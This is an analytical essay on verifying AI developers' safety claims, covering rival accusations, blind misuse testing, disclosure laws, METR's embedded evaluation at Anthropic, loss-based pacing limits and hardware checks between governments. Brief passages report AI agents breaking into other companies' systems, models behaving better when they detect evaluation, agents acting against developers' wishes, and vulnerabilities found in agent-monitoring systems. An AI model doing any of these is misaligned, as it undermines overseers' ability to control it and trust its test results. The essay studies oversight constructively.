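Critics say that American AI companies warn about safety to protect themselves from cheaper Chinese competitors. *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) points out that large American developers are warning about risk just as Chinese open-weight models cut into their commercial advantage. *How US AI executives' calls for a safety slowdown* (Global Times, 2026) makes a similar charge about September's calls for a slowdown.

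The conflict of interest is real, because a business that downloads a Chinese model can run it without paying Anthropic or OpenAI, and the models are close enough in quality to compete. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) cites a July estimate by the British government's AI Security Institute that leading open-weight models were only four to seven months behind the best closed ones in cybersecurity. Most of the capable open-weight models were Chinese. Rules that made companies afraid to use Chinese models would probably bring American developers more customers.

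The timing is weaker evidence of a commercial motive than it looks. Cheaper Chinese models were spreading in the summer of 2026, but OpenAI also disclosed that summer that its agents had broken into other companies' systems. Either could explain why executives became more vocal. OpenAI had also warned about a race without adequate precautions in its 2018 Charter, long before DeepSeek was a serious competitor.

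Global Times supports its charge by noting that the same companies were speeding up their work on computing power and new models, and their preparations to sell shares. This is fair, but OpenAI had also paused some of its training by then. Global Times also has an interest, since its owner would like Chinese models to sell abroad.

American developers do not all behave as the charge predicts. In July, Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, Palantir and more than 20 other companies published a letter against "premature restrictions" on open-weight models (Su, 2026, *Nvidia and 20-plus companies warn against 'premature restrictions' of open-weight models*). Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* reports that OpenAI and Google also signed, although both rely on selling access to closed models. Anthropic was the only frontier developer that declined. The signatories were not neutral either, since Nvidia, for example,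 sells chips that people use to run open models.

Amodei responded that Anthropic had never called for a ban on open models. He described less capable ones as "a public good" and said that forbidding American companies to use Chinese open models would do little to stop hostile governments or criminals. That statement deserves some extra weight because such a ban would probably help Anthropic's sales. But Anthropic also wants limits on chips and distillation, which would hold back its cheaper competitors, so the conflict of interest remains.

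Some critics answer Anthropic's complaints about distillation by pointing out that the company paid $1.5 billion to settle a copyright lawsuit over pirated books. This may make Anthropic look hypocritical, but it has no bearing on whether Chinese developers copied its models.

Anyone with the right hardware can test the safety concern about open weights without trusting Anthropic, by downloading an open-weight model, trying to remove its safeguards and seeing what it will then do. Hedlin shares the concern but thinks the United States should respond by developing safer open-weight models of its own, which would give closed American models more competition. So a person can accept the warning without accepting a policy that protects the companies giving it from competition.

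Congress was considering a one-sided version of this approach. The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026) describes legislation that would promote American open-source models while publicizing the risks of Chinese ones. Some of those risks, such as built-in censorship, may be specific to Chinese models. But users can also remove the safeguards from American open-weight models, so a government that warned only about Chinese ones would mislead users.

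### Signs of misuse

None of these signs proves that a claim about a rival is false, but each is a reason to ask for better evidence before acting on it:

- The speaker condemns a whole country or company without naming a model, a test or a date.
- The evidence concerns the rival's power or intentions, but the conclusion is about its carelessness.
- The speaker gives the rival's failure rate and leaves out the equivalent figure for their own side.
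- An old result stands in for the rival's current models, even though newer tests exist.
- The speaker treats silence as guilt in a field where careful companies seldom publish either.
- The speaker excuses at home what they condemn abroad, such as the release of open weights.
- The speaker would recommend the same policy if the rival turned out to be careful.
- The speaker opposes an independent check that could prove them wrong.

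## How could a claim about a rival's safety be checked?

The claim "Their safeguards are weaker than ours" is too vague to test. To make it testable, the speaker has to name the developer, the safeguard, the date and the point of comparison, and say what finding would prove the claim wrong.

### Turning an accusation into a test

Suppose company A accuses company B of having weaker safeguards. A could make this checkable by claiming that, when the same testers used the same attacks on both companies' public chatbots on December 1, B's gave usable help with making a known pathogen at least 10 percentage points more often than A's. The claim is false if the gap is clearly smaller than 10 points.

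Someone other than A should write the requests, choose the jailbreaks and define "usable help" before seeing any results. Otherwise A could try twenty jailbreaks and report only the one that worked best on B. The graders should not know which model wrote each answer. The test should also include harmless biology questions, so that a model cannot get the best score by refusing everything.

Suppose the testers send 300 dangerous requests to each model. A's model helps with 24 of them (8%) and B's with 36 (12%). The gap is four points, with a margin of error of about five points, so the real gap is probably between −1 and 9 points. A's claim of a 10-point gap is wrong, but the test is too small to show whether B's model is slightly easier to misuse or no different. If the testers sent 2,000 requests to each model and got the same percentages, the margin would shrink to about two points, and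 they could conclude that B's model was somewhat easier to misuse.

Putting the same questions to both companies' chatbots would settle a claim about how the two models respond to one kind of misuse. Checking a claim by company A that company B's staff skipped the biological weapons evaluation before release would require access to B's records or employees, because the chatbot's answers can't show whether the evaluation took place. B could refute the claim with a dated record showing that its staff finished the evaluation and that someone with the power to stop the release saw the result.

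### Published policies and system cards

A company's own documents are the easiest evidence to get. They show what the company has promised, so outsiders can hold it to those promises, but they don't show whether its staff keep them.

Readers also have to check that two documents use words the same way. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to meet California's and the European Union's rules, covers risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident. Its Preparedness Framework sets the threshold at thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A critic could make OpenAI look much stricter or much laxer than a rival by choosing which of these documents to compare with the rival's policy.

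A company can also give a misleading impression without writing anything false. In August 2026 Anthropic said in a public document that AI had sped up its progress, "but not yet by a factor of 2". A twofold speedup is part of Anthropic's test for a highly capable model. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was less certain in the private version. Its central estimate was just under two, which it thought more likely to be too high than too low, but it added that the overall speedup might plausibly have passed two. METR, the nonprofit evaluator, calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two".

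Outside reviewers can find weak reasoning as well as missing facts. In May, METR (2026) concluded that the section on automated research in Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of its staff, which METR thought provided little evidence about the overall level of risk because of its small sample and its framing.

### Testing a rival's model

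Anyone who can use a released model can test how it responds without the developer's permission. Open weights make this easier, because testers can run the model on their own computers and repeat the test later on the same version. A company that serves a closed model can change it at any time, and could in principle recognize the testers' accounts and treat them differently.

Models may also behave better when they detect a test. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, expects models to become more aware of when they are being evaluated (*Perplexity and Intelligence*, 2026). If he is right, good behavior in a test will become weaker evidence of good behavior elsewhere.

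Outside testers need the developer's cooperation to examine a model before its release. When METR (2026) assessed Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1, it had access to the model for 10 business days and could read the model's reasoning. But it based its conclusions mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with an employee. METR was not paid for the work. It drafted the summary, which Anthropic could review and edit before METR approved the final text. METR disclosed all of this, but a reader who knew only that an outside group had evaluated the model might wrongly assume that the group had run all 212 benchmarks itself.

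Competitors can also test each other's models. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's public models, with some of the usual filters relaxed, and published the results in August. Anthropic found that OpenAI's general-purpose models GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing than Anthropic's models to help with misuse, but that OpenAI's reasoning model o3 behaved as well as Anthropic's models or better. OpenAI found that Anthropic's models often refused to answer factual questions when they were unsure, while OpenAI's models answered more often and made more mistakes.

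A competitor has the skill to find faults and a motive to look for them, so Anthropic's praise for OpenAI's o3 is fairly strong evidence. But each company developed its tests while working on its own models, so the tests may have missed weaknesses found only in the other's models. Two companies that expect to test each other again may also be lenient. Neither company learned how the other decided what to release.

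### What employees can reveal

Employees may know that a manager shortened a test or ignored a warning, which outsiders cannot learn by questioning a chatbot. Similarly, a defector gave Western governments crucial evidence about Soviet biological weapons.

A violation is more likely to come out if more people know about it. Suppose 20 employees know that their company skipped a test, and each independently has a 5% chance of reporting it. The chance that at least one does is 64%. If only three know, it is 14%. A company that limits knowledge of its unreleased models to a few people, perhaps for good security reasons, also makes it less likely that anyone will report a problem with them.

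A whistleblower may have a grudge, or may have misunderstood a decision or seen only one part of the company. Investigators can reduce these problems by asking for documents and by interviewing several employees separately, including some who did not volunteer. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* proposes rules on how AI companies use their computing power, and suggests that interviews and legal protection for whistleblowers might be enough to enforce the rules if the penalties were harsh. This approach is more plausible for computing power, which many engineers help to manage, than for a private decision by two executives.

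An employee who speaks up can lose a career or, as Jacob Coxon did when he resigned from Anthropic, a valuable stake in the company. So if a company's staff report few problems, the company may be careful or the staff may be afraid to speak.

### Disclosure and audits required by law

Three American states and the European Union require large developers to disclose some of what they do. The details for the states come from The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) and the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

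| Place | Main requirements | Start |
|---|---|---|
| California (SB 53) | Published safety framework, incident reports within 15 days, protection for whistleblowers | January 2026 |
| New York (RAISE Act) | Published safety framework, incident reports within 72 hours | January 2027 |
| Illinois (SB 315) | Similar rules, plus yearly independent audits from 2028 | January 2027 |
| European Union (AI Act and its Code of Practice) | Risk assessment, a safety framework, reports on models and serious incidents to the EU's AI Office | Obligations since August 2025 |

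Companies can voluntarily sign the European code to show that they comply with the binding AI Act. OpenAI describes its governance framework as a "publicly available summary" of the fuller one it keeps for the code. European officials can therefore learn things about a company that its critics and competitors cannot.

These laws make it riskier for a company to lie, because a false statement can bring a penalty as well as embarrassment. But the penalties may be small. New York's law covers developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, and the maximum fine for a first violation is $1 million, less than 0.2% of a covered developer's annual revenue. A developer that does no business in any of these places has no duty to report, so the laws produce much less information about many Chinese companies than about American ones. Someone comparing the two countries' reported incidents could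 wrongly conclude that companies in one country are more careful, when the difference comes from the reporting laws.

An audit goes further than disclosure because an outsider checks the company's records. But an auditor who only checks whether a company follows its own policy can give a clean report to a company with a weak policy. The auditor also needs an agreed way of measuring the danger. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), commenting on a proposal for governing frontier AI, objects that the proposed audits and comparable transparency reports rely on methods that do not yet exist. Nobody has created a system for certifying assessors either, and the institute expects both to take several years to build.

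In September 2026, President Trump and six companies (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX) signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). The companies have since agreed to hire outside safety auditors by December 31, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026), and have set dates in January for control standards and board reviews.

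The accord leaves open who checks the auditors, which Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, calls a giant loophole. Desai's company sells accredited AI audits, so she would gain from a rule that only accredited firms could do such audits. Her question is still a good one, because a company that chooses its own auditor can pick a lenient one.

### Embedded evaluators

An embedded evaluator is an outside examiner with continuing, employee-like access to a developer. In his September essay, Amodei compared the idea to bank supervision, in which government supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's employees. He wanted evaluators to verify that a company keeps its safety commitments, to report incidents, and to examine both its finished models and how it trains them. Anthropic committed to this without waiting for its competitors.

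A month later, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started giving a METR team this kind of access. It was also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, and had begun talks with other organizations. Anthropic wrote that evaluators should not own shares in the company they examine. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR employees received equipment and space in Anthropic's offices, and that Anthropic kept the right to require some redactions.

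METR published its first results on November 5, after its staff had spent eleven weeks at Anthropic. They started in August, a month before Amodei's pledge. The work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time employees and included about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR accepted no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the project.

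METR's main finding was that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, though METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. This finding about capability shows how quickly the danger may be growing, but not how carefully Anthropic's staff are handling it.

METR's companion report, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), is better evidence about practice. METR agreed with Anthropic that the models the company had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought Anthropic might already have crossed its own early-warning threshold by then. Readers of Anthropic's public report could not have discovered this on their own, because METR relied partly on the private version and other internal data.

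The public still has to trust METR for much of this. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR writes that it could freely share its broadest conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on them, but readers still cannot check METR's reasoning.

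Evaluators with deep access can find problems that others would miss. Earlier in 2026 a METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's systems for monitoring its AI agents and found several new vulnerabilities. But evaluators may come to share the company's view, or avoid harsh conclusions for fear of losing access. AI Futures Project proposes that several groups assess each company and that the government average their estimates, so that no single group decides the result. It still expects companies to pressure the assessors to judge their models safe.

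METR's work at Anthropic also can't show whether Anthropic is more careful than OpenAI. For that, the same evaluators would need similar access to both. METR has come closest to this in a pilot project described in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each let METR examine their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning. METR was assessing the risk that AI agents inside these companies would act against their developers' wishes. No Chinese developer took part, so this access cannot settle claims about China.

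### The petition and the search for a shared limit

More than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed the petition "Pacing the Frontier" in July 2026. It was partly a request for better ways to check on competitors. The signers wanted "technical and governance tools" for controlling the pace of automated AI development, not an immediate halt. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, describes the petition as a request for tools to slow development if that ever becomes necessary. Senior executives also signed it, and Axios reports that OpenAI helped shape the wording.

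In early September, the lead lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws called on all frontier developers to immediately set up a mutually agreed framework for pacing, in a statement published by the New York State Assembly (2026). Such a framework needs a limit that each company can check its competitors against.

On November 22, Pachocki proposed a way to check such a claim. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Pretraining loss measures how badly the model predicts, so lower is better. It is the average, across tokens, of the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct token. With natural logarithms, a model that always gave the correct token a probability of 25% would have a loss of 1.39, and one that always gave it 50% would have a loss of 0.69.

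OpenAI published the losses of 13 of its models, all measured on part of its own code that it had kept out of training. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculate that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and has since fallen seven times as fast, by about 0.156 a year.

Pachocki wants developers to agree on a limit, based on loss and other measurements, and to promise not to cross it until they reach a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. His example of a milestone is a successor to today's method of monitoring models by reading the reasoning they write out. After reaching the milestone, developers could set another limit and milestone. He expects further transformative capabilities when the loss on OpenAI's test reaches roughly 0.68 to 0.70.

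A single number, such as a model's average loss per token, is easier to check than a general promise to be careful, but companies can't directly compare the numbers they have now. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic's models split text into more tokens than OpenAI's do. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, with a total loss of 700. If one splits it into 1,000 tokens and the other into 1,250, their average losses are 0.70 and 0.56, and the second model wrongly looks much more advanced. Measuring loss per character would remove this difference. The companies would also need a shared set of test passages that none of them had trained on, which Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think a third party could produce fairly easily.

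A company might also cheat. Larsen and colleagues imagine a very capable model that never writes the letter Z. It would give zero probability to any token containing that letter, so its measured loss would be infinite and it would appear far from the limit. Auditors would catch something this obvious, but they might miss a subtler trick unless they could read the company's training code and data. Pachocki does not say who would settle disputes about whether a company had cheated.

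Even an honestly reported figure doesn't capture progress made in later stages of training. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, observes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, had similar losses even though the newer model was far more capable. Most of OpenAI's progress in that period came after pretraining, mainly from teaching models to reason. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, had warned that laws built around the scale of pretraining might miss such progress. A company at the limit could keep improving its models in other ways.

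It could also keep inventing better training methods without using them. Larsen and colleagues warn that if the limit were later lifted, or if someone stole the methods, progress could suddenly catch up. They still support the proposal, because a temporary delay gives researchers more time and developers could later add other limits.

On December 4, Anthropic published its own loss curve. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, calls Pachocki's article a valuable contribution in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) and says Anthropic is eager to work on shared measures. He also thinks that using loss as the basis for a limit has drawbacks that a complete system would have to address. His reply came within two weeks of OpenAI's disclosure. So far, the companies have shared measurements but have not agreed on a limit.

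If they do agree on one, Zarkesh expects they will still have to trust each other to some extent, because even outside evaluators will face ambiguous cases. A limit on loss would show only whether a company had stopped at the agreed point, not whether it used the extra time to make its models safer.

### Checks between governments

American and Chinese officials can't send auditors into each other's AI companies to check their safety precautions. Most proposals for verifying an agreement between the two countries therefore start with computing hardware, because training a frontier model takes a great deal of it.

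Someone might notice a banned training run because it would need a large data center. Suppose an agreement bans training runs of more than 5 × 10²⁶ calculations, and a modern chip performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful calculations a second. Finishing such a run in 100 days would take about 145,000 chips. If each needs 1.4 kilowatts, including cooling, the data center would draw about 200 megawatts, as much as a small city. Satellites can photograph a building of that size and its power supply, much as Corona satellites photographed missile bases.

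A picture of a data center doesn't show whether its chips are training a new model or running an existing one for customers. A government could also make training harder to detect by spreading it over ten smaller sites or taking longer to finish it. Other proposals try to close these gaps.

| Method | What it could show | State of development |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite images and power use | Where large data centers are and roughly how big | Works now for large sites |
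| Records of chip sales and owners | How much computing power each company has | Works in part, but misses smuggled chips |
| Location checks built into chips | Whether a chip is where its owner says it is | Technically possible, but no agreement uses it |
| Secure logs of what chips did | Whether a declared chip took part in a banned run | Mostly research |
| Inspections of data centers | Whether equipment and records match what a country declared | Common for nuclear sites, but no American–Chinese agreement for AI |
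| Joint testing of models | How a particular model behaves | Some governments do it with allies |

In 2023, the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit described a way to use secure logs. Each chip would occasionally save a fingerprint of the model it was training. The developer would keep a record of the whole training run, and inspectors would repeat a few randomly chosen parts of the run. If their results matched the saved fingerprints, the record would probably be genuine, and inspectors could use it to see how large the run had been.

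Inspectors could check a random sample of chips instead of every one. If 1% of a country's declared chips had been used in a secret training run, a random sample of 300 would have about a 95% chance of including at least one of them. But the sample would cover only declared chips, so governments would still need satellites, sales records and informants to look for hidden data centers.

None of this directly measures how careful a developer is about safety. A government that knew the exact number of calculations in every Chinese training run would still not know whether anyone had tested the resulting model. Biological weapons inspectors had a similar problem when they could see a laboratory's equipment but could not tell what its staff intended to do with it.

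As a partial solution, AI Futures Project suggests requiring precautions that use up hardware. For example, a government could make companies use at least 25% of their computing power for safety research and at least 70% for serving customers, which would leave at most 5% for making models more capable. Since safety research and ordinary research are hard to tell apart, companies would have to publish the results and most of the code from the safety share. A company that secretly used that share to improve its models would give its discoveries to its competitors. Auditors could check the percentages, although a company might still do useless safety research to fill its quota. The group designed the rule for American companies but thinks it could also work internationally.

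Joint testing usually checks a claim about safeguards more directly. American and British government institutes jointly tested models from Anthropic and OpenAI before their release in late 2024, so the method works between allies. Governments that distrust each other could start by agreeing on a set of tests, running them on their own countries' models and exchanging the results. Each could then repeat the tests on any of the other's models it could obtain. Repeating the tests would currently favor the United States, because many leading Chinese models have open weights and the best American ones do not.

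Governments might hesitate to share their hardest tests, since a list of questions about biological weapons could help someone build such a weapon. They could begin with less dangerous subjects, such as whether AI agents obey instructions to stop. The incident channel that the United States and China agreed on in September 2026 could also be useful, but it relies on each government to report its own country's accidents.

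### What checks can give away

A developer that gives evaluators deeper access has more to lose from a leak. Evaluators who study several competitors must also avoid passing information from one to another, even by accident. METR's *How We Protect Confidential Information* (2026) describes six levels of secrecy. At the strictest, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they discuss it only by code name. These precautions take time and make it harder for colleagues to check each other's work.

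A check can also intensify a race even if nothing leaks. Pachocki acknowledges that publishing OpenAI's losses shows competitors more clearly where the company stands. A competitor might learn from them that it is further behind than it thought, or that much faster progress is possible. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, teams take more risks when they know each other's capabilities. A reader of METR's November report could take the finding about Anthropic's speed as a reason to hurry.

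Evaluators can reduce this danger by publishing more about a company's practices than about its models' abilities. They could report whether staff completed the required tests before a release and whether managers overruled the safety team, without describing how the company trained the model or how well it performed. But evaluators can't always describe a company's practices without revealing something about its models' abilities. When OpenAI announced that Astra required its strictest level of cybersecurity safeguards, it also revealed how dangerous the model was.

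A company can also use the need for secrecy as an excuse to hide something embarrassing. An evaluator can guard against this by insisting, before the work begins, on the right to publish its main conclusions and to say when a redaction has removed evidence for them. METR had both rights at Anthropic, which is how the public learned that most of the best evidence was missing.
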